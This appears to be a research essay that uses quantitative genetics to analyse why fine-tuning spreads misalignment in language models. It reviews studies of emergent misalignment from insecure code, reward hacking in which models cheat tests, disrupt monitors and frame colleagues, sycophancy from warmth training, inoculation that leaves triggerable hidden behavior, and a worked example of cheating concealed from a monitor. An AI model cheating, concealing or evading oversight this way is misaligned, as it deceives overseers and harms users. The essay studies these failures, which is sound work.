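Consider a network with three parameters and two behaviors. Writing insecure code has the gradient (1, 1, 0), and giving malicious advice has the gradient (0, 1, 1). The middle parameter affects both behaviors, as a pleiotropic gene would, while each of the others affects only one. Each behavior's overlap with itself is 1 + 1 = 2, and their overlap with each other is 1, from the middle parameter. The overlap matrix is therefore

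K = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

Suppose the objective rewards insecure code and neither rewards nor penalizes malicious advice, so the pressure is (1, 0). Training moves the parameters in the direction (1, 1, 0). Insecure code rises by 2 and malicious advice by 1, a shift of (2, 1). All of the increase in malicious advice is an indirect response.

The autonomy of code is the fraction of its change that would remain if advice had to stay fixed. The part of the step (1, 1, 0) that lies along the advice gradient is (0, 0.5, 0.5). Removing it leaves (1, 0.5, −0.5), which changes advice by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and code by 1.5. The autonomy of code is therefore 1.5/2 = 0.75, compared with an average of 0.67 for the animal behaviors in the previous section. The formula 1 − r² gives the same answer, with a normalized overlap of r = 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. A developer could get this result by adding a pressure of −0.5 on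 advice, for example with training examples that penalize malicious answers, since K times (1, −0.5) is (1.5, 0).

### The same shift from different causes

In another network, insecure code again has the gradient (1, 1, 0), but malicious advice has the gradient (1, −1, 0). Both behaviors use the same two parameters, but their overlap is 1 − 1 = 0, so sharing parameters is not enough to produce a correlated response. The overlap matrix is [[2, 0], [0, 2]]. If the objective also rewards malicious advice, half as strongly as insecure code, the pressure is (1, 0.5) and the shift is again (2, 1).

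| | Network with overlap | Network without overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap matrix | [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | [[2, 0], [0, 2]] |
| Pressure on code and advice | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| Observed shift | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Direct part of the change in advice | 0 | 1 |
| Indirect part of the change in advice | 1 | 0 |
| Shift without any pressure on advice | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |

Someone who sees only the model before and after training cannot tell these cases apart. The shift is compatible with a constraint explanation, in which advice changed because it overlaps with code, and with an explanation in which the objective favored both. (Favoring both is not yet an optimized package. For that, the objective would have to score the combination above its parts, so that the pressure on each behavior grew with the other.)

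Breeders face the same ambiguity and resolve it by estimating G separately. *Analysis of historical selection in winter wheat* describes how to solve Lande's equation for the selection gradients, using the observed response and the G matrix, and then separate direct from indirect selection. In the same way, multiplying the shift (2, 1) by the inverse of each network's K gives a pressure of (1, 0) for the network with overlap and (1, 0.5) for the network without it.

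For a model, researchers can in principle measure both factors instead of inferring one from the other. The training software already computes the loss gradient, and it can compute a behavior's gradient in the same way. But biologists have to estimate G from the resemblance between relatives, which takes hundreds of animals and leaves wide margins of error.

The total change in a behavior, −∇b · ∇L, does not depend on which other behaviors the researcher lists, so omitting one cannot make the prediction wrong the way omitting a trait can in biology. The list does affect how the change is divided into direct and indirect parts. In emergent misalignment, for example, the loss covers only answers to coding requests. If the behavior is how the model answers other questions, the pressure on it is zero and its change is entirely indirect. But if the researcher treats malicious intent as a single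 behavior that can appear in both code and advice, some of the pressure on it is direct.

### Where the structure of the data enters

The equation's only two factors are pressure and overlap, so the structure of the training data can matter only by changing them. Suppose many of the insecure-code examples also contain a malicious remark. The training data then puts pressure on malicious speech as well as on insecure code, and both will increase even in a network where they don't overlap.

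Data can also change the overlap, often before fine-tuning starts. If people who share software exploits in the pretraining text also tend to give malicious advice there, a network may learn parameters that increase or decrease both behaviors together. Its advice gradient might then be (0, 1, 1) instead of (1, −1, 0). Later fine-tuning on code alone, with no examples of malicious advice, would then increase such advice.

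Surface features work in a similar way. A behavior's gradient depends on the prompts used to measure it, and prompts formatted like the training examples will probably give a gradient that overlaps more with the training gradient. This may be why relabeling the speakers made such a difference in Betley and colleagues' experiment on models that had only been pretrained.

The data-structure explanation is therefore a claim about where the pressure or the overlap came from. It can be true alongside either of the other two explanations.

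### Where the parallel fails

G describes variation among individuals. If every animal in a population were genetically identical, G would be zero and selection would change nothing. The overlap matrix does not depend on such variation, so even a single network has one.

The two can still be related through an imaginary population. Copy the network many times and add a small random number, with variance σ², to each parameter of each copy independently. The covariance between two behaviors across the copies is then approximately σ² K_ij. In a real population, the gene variants themselves may be correlated, and the G matrix has the form

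G = J C Jᵀ

where J contains the effect of each gene on each trait and C contains the variances and covariances of the genes. Pleiotropy is a property of J, and linkage disequilibrium is a property of C. Plain gradient descent corresponds to a C with equal variances and no covariances, so everything that ties behaviors together in K is of the pleiotropic kind. Selection-induced linkage disequilibrium, the geneticists' adaptive explanation, has no counterpart in the overlap matrix. An adaptive explanation of a model's behavior has to look to the pressure instead, or to the earlier training that shaped the gradients.

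A network also has no recombination to break up associations. Its parameters stay fixed after training stops, so a shift caused by direct pressure lasts as long as one caused by overlap. Waiting for the association to decay, as Conner did with the radishes, therefore could not distinguish the two causes.

The optimizer can create another difference between breeding and gradient descent. G is symmetric, so selection on boldness changes aggressiveness as much as equal selection on aggressiveness changes boldness. The effects can be unequal under Adam, a widely used optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter. Malladi and colleagues show that early in training, Adam uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves each parameter by roughly the same amount. Suppose that one behavior has the gradient (3, 1, 0) and another has (1, 0, 0). Under plain gradient descent, equal pressure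 on either moves the other by 3. With sign-based steps, training on the first behavior moves the second by 1, while training on the second moves the first by 3.

Finally, the overlap can change during a training run. Ridenhour (2026) notes in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* that G also changes over evolutionary time, but a network can go from no overlap to a large overlap without any change in the objective. In a third network, for example, insecure code equals θ₁ + θ₂, so its gradient is again (1, 1, 0), but malicious advice equals θ₁θ₂ + θ₃. If all three parameters start at zero, the advice gradient is (0, 0, 1) and its overlap with the code gradient is zero. Training on code alone raises θ₁ and θ₂ together. Once each reaches a value t, the advice gradient is (t, t, 1) and the overlap is 2t. When t reaches 1, code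 has risen by 2 and advice by 1.

The shift is again (2, 1), but this time there is no initial overlap and the objective puts no pressure on advice. A researcher who measured the overlap only at the start would wrongly conclude that the objective had rewarded malicious advice.

Large steps cause the same instability in breeding and in gradient descent. Ridenhour considers a trait whose log fitness falls by ax²/2 at a distance x from the best value. If the genetic variance is p, the distance after one generation is (1 − pa)x. The population approaches the best value if pa is below 2, jumps back and forth across it forever if pa is exactly 2, and moves farther away each generation if pa is above 2. Replacing the variance with the learning rate gives the standard stability limit for gradient descent.

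### Whether gradient descent is a form of selection

Because the equations match so closely, some theorists regard gradient descent as a kind of selection. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, argues that the mathematics of evolution has always used gradients, and describes Lande's equation as "literally gradient ascent". The paper proves that stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses a random batch of examples, becomes a faithful simulation of an asexual population once it includes the right noise. This noise represents genetic drift, the random element in which lineages survive. To a first approximation, its covariance must be

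W = μ²I − (V_new − V_old)

where μ is the mutation rate, I is the identity matrix, and V is the variance within the simulated subpopulation, which acts as the learning rate. If the learning rate is constant, the last term vanishes and the noise is the same in every direction. Adam does not qualify until Grimmer alters its momentum term, which carries part of earlier steps into later ones.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, offers a more general scheme:

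Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f pushes toward improvement, the metric M rescales or redirects the push, the bias b covers influences such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, f is the selection gradient and M is the covariance matrix. In plain gradient descent, f is −∇L and M is the learning rate. Bayesian updating, a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, also fits the scheme. Grimmer objects that the law can be used to classify an algorithm but not to determine whether any evolutionary process could carry it out, and that Frank adds the noise term without deriving it from genetic drift. The law's breadth is a further problem. Since Bayesian updating also satisfies the law, the fact that gradient descent satisfies it is only weak evidence that gradient descent is selection.

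Vanchurin similarly compares genes to a network's weights and traits to its neuron states. On this account, which learning algorithm evolution most resembles depends on the covariance of the noise in evolutionary change, which nobody has measured directly.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, proposes that selection requires features that vary randomly, states that differ in how long they persist, and enough continuity that each state persists about as well as the ones just before it. By this definition, selection can happen without a population or reproduction. Stochastic gradient descent seems to meet the three conditions. Random batches make the parameters vary. Gradients are smaller near the optimum, so parameters there change more slowly and persist longer than those far from it. A small learning rate provides the continuity.

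Arthur acknowledges that the variation is not completely random, because the gradient directs it. But Arthur sees little harm in including biased search, and compares it to selective breeding.

In breeding, however, variants arise regardless of what the breeder wants, and the breeder then chooses among them. Gradient descent calculates an improvement directly, without first producing a set of variants to choose from. Arthur includes the example mainly to stimulate ideas, so the paper does not depend on it.

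This objection matters for correlated behaviors. Predators can favor sticklebacks that are both bold and aggressive only if the population also includes fish with other combinations of these traits. Gradient descent does not compare variants in this way. When a model becomes malicious after training on insecure code, it has not outcompeted a version that wrote insecure code and stayed benign, because no such version existed. Calling the process "selection" wrongly suggests that this competition took place. The split into pressure and overlap still holds, because it follows from the chain rule alone.

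### How well the linear picture predicts fine-tuning

The equation db/dt = Kp is exact for infinitely small steps. Using it to predict a whole fine-tuning run requires two more assumptions, which Malladi and colleagues call linearization and fixed features. Linearization means each step changes the output by about the amount the gradient implies, and fixed features means the gradients stay roughly as they were before training.

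They tested these assumptions on 14 language tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a review. The kernel computed before training often described fine-tuning well, but not always, and it needed a suitable prompt. Adding a phrase like "It was ___" to a review turns the task into filling in a blank, which the model had already learned in pretraining, so its weights don't have to change much. This gives some reason to expect the kernel to describe short fine-tunes on familiar material, though choosing one word to fill a blank is much simpler than writing the open-ended answers in studies of emergent misalignment.

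Developers can also push training toward the linear regime. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters and proved an upper bound on the gap between the real model and its linear approximation. Their main tests used LoRA adapters on RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters. On a task about whether sentences are grammatical, a moderate penalty reduced the gap from 1.47 to 1.12 with almost no loss of accuracy. On movie reviews, the gap rose from 2.79 without a penalty to 3.40 with a weak one, but fell to 2.30 with the moderate one. Training therefore seems able to encourage linearity, but linearity can't be assumed.

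Nadaf ran the most direct test on emergent misalignment. For each of 75 groups of prompts, the study measured a margin, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length. It then forecast the change in each margin by taking the dot product of the margin's gradient with the first Adam step of fine-tuning, and compared the forecast with the actual change. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.80 at checkpoints up to step 375. For a given forecast, the margin had moved almost the same amount by step 20 as by step 375, which suggests that most of the predictable change happened very early.

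This result supports the linear picture, but much of it arises because some prompts are easier to move than others, whatever the training data. The forecast was much less accurate at separating harmful data from harmless data. The first step on insecure code had a cosine of 0.0192 with the margin's gradient, where 1 would mean the same direction. The cosine was higher for ordinary chat, at 0.0233, and higher still, at 0.0316, for insecure code scrambled so that the answers no longer fit the prompts. It was about 0.000003 for a random direction, so real text of any kind overlaps with misalignment thousands of times more than expected by chance.

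Intent did have an effect. The first step toward misalignment was about 7% larger for insecure code than for the same code presented as educational. The difference had the expected sign in 69% of the prompt groups, but it did not appear in the models' written answers. The first-order account may also miss something. In three models that others had made broadly misaligned with bad advice, the total parameter change pointed five to seven times less strongly toward the margin than a single first step on insecure code did. All these results come from one model with 14 billion parameters.

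Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, found a clearer difference between harmful and harmless data, but in models that were already misaligned. They took one Qwen and one Mistral model fine-tuned on insecure code, collected each model's misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, and computed the gradients of these answers. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how well their gradients matched those of the misaligned answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in the Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in the Qwen model, the latter not far above the 50% expected by chance. The overlap may have grown during training, so the figures do not show that it existed beforehand.

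A second experiment tested whether removing training data with high overlap makes a model safer. The researchers scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by how well their gradients matched those of unsafe answers, and removed the top 20%. They then tested models trained on the rest with an automated attack that searches for prompts that defeat a model's safety training. The attack's success rate fell by up to 22%, a better result than when a language model chose which examples to remove. Overlap thus seems to identify data that affects safety, including data that looks harmless, even if it predicts the size of the effect only roughly.

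### When orthogonal updates bend

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's safety training. This is surprising if safe behavior depends on only a few directions in parameter space, because most fine-tuning should then barely move the model along them. In a model with a billion parameters, a random direction has, on average, only a millionth of its squared length inside any given 1,000-dimensional subspace. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that updates can start out orthogonal to the safety-relevant directions and later turn toward them.

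Their theory assumes that the original model is already at its best on the safety behavior. The behavior's gradient is zero there, so its overlap with any other gradient is also zero, and the linear equation predicts no change. Damage then depends on curvature, meaning how sharply the behavior worsens as the parameters move away from that point. The safety-relevant directions are the few in which it worsens fastest.

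Write g for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H for the matrix of its second derivatives. After a short time t, the parameters have moved by approximately

−t g + ½ t² H g

If g has a substantial component in the safety-relevant directions, movement along them grows in proportion to t. The damage grows with the square of the movement, so it grows with t². If g has no component in those directions, the term t g contributes no movement along them, but H g still can. The movement then grows with t² and the damage with t⁴.

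Two parameters are enough to show how the training path can bend. Let x serve the new task and y control safety, and let the fine-tuning loss be −x + cxy, with c > 0. At the origin, the gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first increases x and leaves y alone. After training for time t, x is about t and the slope of the loss in y is about ct, so training pushes y down. By then y has moved to about −ct²/2. If safety worsens by ½λy², the damage is about λc²t⁴/8, and doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16. Because the damage grows slowly at first and then steeply, a gradual process could look like a sudden collapse. A filter that only checks whether the first update is orthogonal to the safety-relevant directions would miss this damage.

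Mathematically, this will happen early in training if certain conditions hold, but it is less clear whether they hold in real models. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets and had another model rate their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. They also computed an overlap score, which is the share of the finished parameter change that lies in directions to which safe answers are sensitive. When training updated all the parameters, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones. Llama's harmfulness rating, for example, rose from 1.11 to 3.65 after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but only to 1.38 after fine-tuning on 100 random math problems.

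However, the overlap score did not always match the change in harmfulness. The same math problems raised Qwen's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.78 it reached after training on risky financial advice, even though the benign datasets had much lower overlap scores. Harmfulness also rose to about 3.7 in both models after training on 100 harmless-looking examples that earlier researchers had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data, yet the overlap score for these examples did not stand out. With LoRA adapters, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

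More importantly, these experiments do not test the bend itself. The overlap score uses the parameter change after training, so a high value could come from updates that pointed in a harmful direction from the first step. This is a serious possibility because Nadaf found that ordinary text overlapped with misalignment immediately. The researchers did not measure the decisive quantity, which is how far H g points into the safety-relevant directions, and described the second-order calculation as computationally prohibitive. That is true of the full matrix H, which has a row and a column for every parameter. But testing the theory requires only the product of H with a single gradient, which standard software can calculate with a few times the computation needed for the gradient itself, so a direct test may be feasible.

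## What counts as adaptive when the objective is known

Biologists usually have to infer what selection favored in an animal's past. Engineers choose a model's objective, but they cannot tell whether a correlated shift is adaptive just by reading that objective. "The objective is known" can mean three different things. Engineers know the formula of the loss. They can measure what the loss rewards on the training examples, although they often do not. They cannot look up what it favors on other prompts, because the formula does not cover those prompts.

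Having the formula removes one difficulty that biologists face. Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, argues that anyone who claims an organism is optimized should define the quantity it maximizes, explain what limits that quantity, and show that the organism comes close to the limit. In insect eyes, for example, smaller lenses provide more pixels, but diffraction blurs each one more. For lenses of width d on a head of radius R, the spacing between pixels is about d/R and the blur is about λ/d, where λ is the wavelength of light. The best compromise is d = √(λR), and lens widths across many insect species do grow with the square root of head size. Bialek therefore treats Gould and Lewontin's "spandrels" essay as a caution to do this kind of calculation, not as an objection to explanations by optimization.

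Bialek adds that the problem must be hard. If many mechanisms score well, the principle predicts little about which one will appear. This is a serious difficulty for emergent misalignment, because a malicious model and a careless one could both fit the insecure code examples.

### What the training examples reward

Many developers train models to maximize a reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, write the objective as

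E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π₀ and π are the answer probabilities of the starting and trained models, D_KL measures how far apart they are, and β sets the size of the penalty. The model that maximizes this objective is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

so each answer's probability rises or falls according to its reward.

The reward is a single number, but it combines many properties of an answer, such as helpfulness and honesty. It may also include properties nobody intended to reward, such as heavy formatting if raters tend to prefer it. In a controlled test, Bhalla's group altered the training data for 5% of prompts so that the preferred answers showed a trait such as overconfidence, and this was enough to make Llama-3.1-8B show it too. A behavior can therefore look like a side effect when a small part of the data rewards it directly.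 Researchers need to examine the data before they conclude that the objective did not favor a behavior.

### Strict and weak packages

An objective can favor two behaviors by rewarding each separately, or by rewarding the combination more than the sum of the rewards for each alone. The second case corresponds to correlational selection in biology. The garter snakes described earlier come from *Correlational Selection for Color Pattern and Antipredator Behavior in the Garter Snake* (Brodie, 1992). Stewart and Day (2014) plot the snakes' survival against color pattern and escape behavior and get a saddle-shaped surface. At its center, a small change in either trait alone barely affects survival, so both selection gradients are zero, but selection still favors particular combinations of the two.

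Behaviors form a strict optimized package if the objective gives their combination a higher score than the sum of their separate scores. They form a weak package if it rewards each one separately. Suppose a model is learning to write programs that pass a set of tests. It can cheat on the tests, and it can conceal what its program does. The table shows three possible reward schemes.

| | Neither | Cheats only | Conceals only | Both | Bonus for the combination |
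|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only cheating pays | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak package | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Strict package | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The strict scheme could arise if a monitor cancelled the reward for any cheating it detected, so that cheating earned reward only when the model concealed it. The last column corresponds to γ₁₂, the correlational selection term in the fitness regression.

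Suppose each behavior appears independently in 10% of the starting model's answers, and β is 1/3, so one point of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by e³, or about 20. Under the formula for the best model, if only cheating is rewarded, the model cheats in 69% of its answers and still conceals in 10%. Under the weak scheme, each behavior rises to 69%, and the two appear together in 48% of answers, the rate expected by chance. Under the strict scheme, each rises to only 24%, but they appear together in 17% of answers, compared with the 6% expected by chance.

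A strict package therefore makes the behaviors correlate across a single model's answers, much as correlational selection creates linkage disequilibrium across a population of animals. The incentive for each behavior also depends on how often the model does the other. The average gain from cheating is 0.1 if the model conceals in 10% of its answers and 0.9 if it conceals in 90%. A weak package makes both behaviors more common without linking them, and engineers could stop rewarding concealment without reducing the incentive to cheat.

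### The argument from unscored prompts

Emergent misalignment seems to be neither kind of package, because the malicious answers appear on prompts that the training data did not include. The argument has four premises:

1. A correlated shift is adaptive only if the objective scored the model with the shift higher than an otherwise similar model without it.
2. The fine-tuning loss depends only on what the model does with the training prompts.
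3. Two models that behave identically on those prompts therefore have the same loss, however differently they answer other questions.
4. The malicious answers are responses to other questions.

The loss therefore did not favor the malicious model over a benign one that writes the same insecure code, so the shift is not adaptive. Philosophers of biology would say there was selection of malicious advice but not selection for it.

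The argument assumes that such a benign twin is possible, meaning that a model can learn to write the insecure code without becoming malicious. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) came close to producing one in *Inoculation Prompting*, using a method described below. Their models still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions.

If misalignment persists because no training example scores it, adding examples that do should remove it, but perhaps only on similar prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, and fewer than 2.1% of GPT-4.1's. The rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3% when a system prompt instructed the models to format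 their answers as Python strings. The ordinary conversations had presumably scored few answers in that format, so we would expect this result if the argument is right.

One objection is that the effective objective also includes a preference for small or simple changes. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is an explicit example, and on the training prompts it can favor a behavior that doesn't affect the reward. Suppose the starting model cheats in 10% of its answers and conceals in 10%, as before, but now half of its cheating answers also conceal. If only cheating is rewarded, concealment rises from 10% to 36%. Learning to cheat openly would move the model further from its starting point and so incur a larger penalty.

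However, this does not help with prompts outside the training set, because training computes the penalty only on prompts in that set. If the penalty covered other prompts, the best model would behave exactly like the starting model wherever there was no reward. A preference for small changes in output would therefore work against emergent misalignment.

The objection is stronger if the preference is for small or simple changes in the parameters, which gradient descent may have even if nobody wrote it into the objective. General malice might then be easier to learn than malice confined to code. The next section discusses this possibility under the efficiency and stability of general solutions. But the objective would still not reward malicious advice. The advice would appear because it was hard to separate from malicious code, so this is a constraint explanation, even though it is phrased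 in terms of objectives.

Another objection is that an earlier stage of training may have scored the behavior. Pretraining rewards accurate predictions of text, including text in which people who write malicious code also say malicious things. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on one behavior could bring out another if they first trained the model on documents that described the two together. So the argument shows only that the shift is not adaptive with respect to the fine-tuning objective. A later section discusses how to classify what the model learned in pretraining.

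### Warmth and sycophancy

It is harder to say what the objective favored when researchers train a model to be warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) collected 3,667 chatbot responses from 1,617 real conversations. They had GPT-4o rewrite each response in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy, and fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses. They tested the models on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

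The warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and to 12.1 points when they also expressed emotion. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so the extra errors did not come from a general loss of ability. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates.

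The researchers intended the training data to reward warmth without rewarding errors. The target answers were supposed to be as accurate as the original responses, and to the extent that they were, the loss favored accuracy together with warmth. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, as many as 6% of the rewrites could have contained mistakes.

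A control experiment provides better evidence. The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. According to the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o made the cold responses by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Most factual mistakes that the warm rewriting introduced should therefore have carried over to the cold data. Since the cold models did not get consistently worse, such mistakes probably didn't cause the warm models' higher error rates.

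The cold control cannot rule out the possibility that the warm data rewarded mild sycophancy along with warmth, which would be a weak package. The instructions for the warm version asked for reassurance and for validation of the user's feelings, and the instructions for the cold version removed both. Validating someone's feelings is different from endorsing their beliefs, but some of the warm responses may have done both. Researchers could check this by rating how much the warm and original responses agree with users' mistaken claims. Real chat logs may contain few exchanges in which the model corrects a user's false claim, so the loss may barely have scored such corrections, the behavior that deteriorated most.

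The link between warmth and error also seems to predate the warmth training. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three of the original models to be warm, without any fine-tuning, accuracy often fell too. With false beliefs in the prompt, it fell by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 in Llama-70b. The effect was smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning, but these models had never trained on the warmth data, so that data cannot have created the link.

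Ibrahim's group suggests two possible origins. Warmth and honesty may often conflict in human conversation, and models may have learned this from text. Or human raters may have rewarded warm answers over correct ones at an earlier stage of training. In that case, the earlier objective contained a weak package if raters rewarded warmth and agreement separately, or a strict one if they gave extra credit for agreeing warmly. The study did not test these possibilities.

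### Reward hacking

In the warmth study, the unwanted behavior was at least close to what the data rewarded. Reward hacking during reinforcement learning can affect behavior much further from the training task. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks whose tests could be cheated. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, which included opportunities to disrupt a monitoring system and to frame a colleague.

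Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open models. The reward weighted passing the tests four times as heavily as formatting the reasoning correctly. A successful cheat counted as a pass, so the objective directly favored cheating. Framing a colleague earned no reward because no training task involved it.

The reward may have reinforced more than cheating, however. In one version of the experiment, the prompt included a description of the available cheats and an instruction not to use them. A model that cheated anyway earned a reward for ignoring instructions, and its later misbehavior could be further disobedience. But disobedience can't be the whole explanation, because models also misbehaved in a version where they learned about the cheats from synthetic documents and the prompts didn't mention them. The highest rate of framing a colleague was 65% in that version, compared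 with 27% among the most misaligned models in the version with the instruction.

The results also varied much more than the reward did. In the version with the instruction, all four models learned to cheat in most runs, but their misalignment was not consistently high. In the version with documents, one 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials with one random seed and 39% with another. The figures for a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model were 25% and 15%. Two GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat in this version.

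As a control, the researchers ran the same training with the cheats disabled. The larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned than its control. The evidence for the smaller one was weaker, because its control had also become more misaligned. In two of the four models, misalignment had already increased after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. The reward explains why models learned to cheat, but it explains much less well the other misbehavior, which differed widely between models that earned the same reward in the same way.

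### Same answers, different requests

Researchers can test the role of the objective more directly by keeping the training answers fixed and changing the requests. In Betley and colleagues' educational control, users ask for the insecure code. Dubiński's group repeated this control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. The insecure code alone is therefore not enough to explain the spread of misalignment in this model.

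The objective still differed between the two cases. The loss for an answer y is −log p(y | s, x), where x is the user's request and s is the system prompt, so changing the request changes the loss even if the answer stays the same. If a model initially writes insecure code 1% of the time after an ordinary request and 50% of the time when asked for it, as in the educational version, the initial loss is 4.6 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. The model has less to learn in the educational version, where making insecure code 99% likely requires raising its log-odds by 4.6, compared with 9.2 after the ordinary request.

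Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. Developers use a system prompt to ask for the unwanted trait during training, then remove the prompt before using the model. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Models trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the researchers trained models on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", broad misalignment fell sharply, but the models still wrote insecure code without the prompt.

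Bhalla and colleagues explain this by arguing that if the prompt already makes the unwanted trait more likely, it accounts for the part of the reward that favored the trait, and the model learns mainly from what is left. Other experiments by Tan's group support this account. A placebo prompt with similar wording but no mention of errors in the code did not prevent misalignment. The group also taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment with Alice, who wrote in capitals.

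However, a prompt can also reduce the spread without accounting for the trait. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke) shows that training with any fixed prompt can make the model's new behavior depend on that prompt, so the behavior disappears in tests without it. This probably explains part of the benefit of inoculation, but not all of it. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, prompts that asked for the trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did. A strong inoculation prompt lowered the misalignment rate from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

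The models may still have learned the unwanted trait. When Dubiński's group presented the standard questions as class material, the GPT-4.1 models trained on educational requests gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while those trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o showed little of this effect. In GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code, even a harmless system prompt about seeking the truth could bring misaligned answers back.

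In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) found further evidence that inoculation hides the trait. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on reckless sports advice, replacing the English prompt with a new token that users cannot type. After training with an English prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when given that prompt again. After training with the new token, it gave them only 0.1% of the time when given the same English prompt. Their analysis indicates that the harmful behavior was still in the model and could be triggered by an input that users cannot type.

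How well inoculation works depends on the behavior and the training method. Africa and Holmes's method failed on sycophancy and harassment. According to *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, inoculated models rarely learn to correct a user's false claim. In reinforcement learning, MacDiarmid's group found that inoculation substantially reduced misalignment, but Golechha and colleagues got unclear results and saw the most monitor disruption and framing under inoculation prompts. The educational control also failed in the small Qwen model that Nadaf tested.

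Where these controls work, they show that the objective matters, because changing the request changes both the loss and how far the malicious behavior spreads. None of the training sets scored malicious answers to unrelated questions, so the controls do not show that the loss favored such answers. A more plausible explanation is that training on ordinary requests paired with insecure code directly favored something broad, such as a willingness to harm the user, and that shared parameters carried the change to other prompts. The malice in the code would then be adaptive, and the malicious advice would be an indirect response.

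That broad trait need not be visible in the training answers. Tan and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The "malicious, evil assistant" prompt reduced this misalignment too, although the answers contained nothing malicious. If the prompt worked by accounting for malice, the model must have associated malice with unpopular tastes before this training.

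## What counts as a constraint when parameters are shared

All of a model's behaviors depend on the same parameters, so sharing alone cannot explain why some behaviors change together and others do not. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, for example, warmth training made models worse at correcting false beliefs but barely affected their mathematics. Anyone proposing a constraint explanation therefore has to identify a specific overlap between two behaviors and describe the trade-off involved in changing only one of them.

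*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies an overlap of this kind. The paper examines why fine-tuning on harmless examples makes models stop refusing harmful requests, and traces the damage mainly to the last layers, where the model settles on a refusal or an answer. Harmless examples chosen at random did about as much damage as those whose gradients conflicted most with safety, so the researchers rejected gradient conflict as the main cause. When they copied internal activations between the models from before and after fine-tuning, the final layer had the most influence on whether the model refused. The copying experiment could have refuted their explanation, whereas no experiment could refute the bare claim that two behaviors share parameters.

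### The cost of changing one behavior alone

The distinction between absolute and relative constraints applies to models as well as animals. Under a relative constraint, some parameter settings produce insecure code without malicious advice, but training reaches them only with extra pressure, a larger parameter change, or a worse fit to the data.

The size of the parameter change is easy to calculate in the earlier example, where insecure code had the gradient (1, 1, 0) and malicious advice had the gradient (0, 1, 1). The shortest step that raises insecure code by 2 is (1, 1, 0), which has length 1.41 and also raises malicious advice by 1. The shortest step that raises code by 2 and leaves advice alone is (4/3, 2/3, −2/3), which has length 1.63. Staying narrow therefore takes a parameter change about 15% larger. In general, the ratio of the two lengths is

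1/√(1 − r²)

where r is the normalized overlap and 1 − r² is the autonomy. At r = 0.99 the narrow step is about seven times as long, and at r = 1 there is no narrow step.

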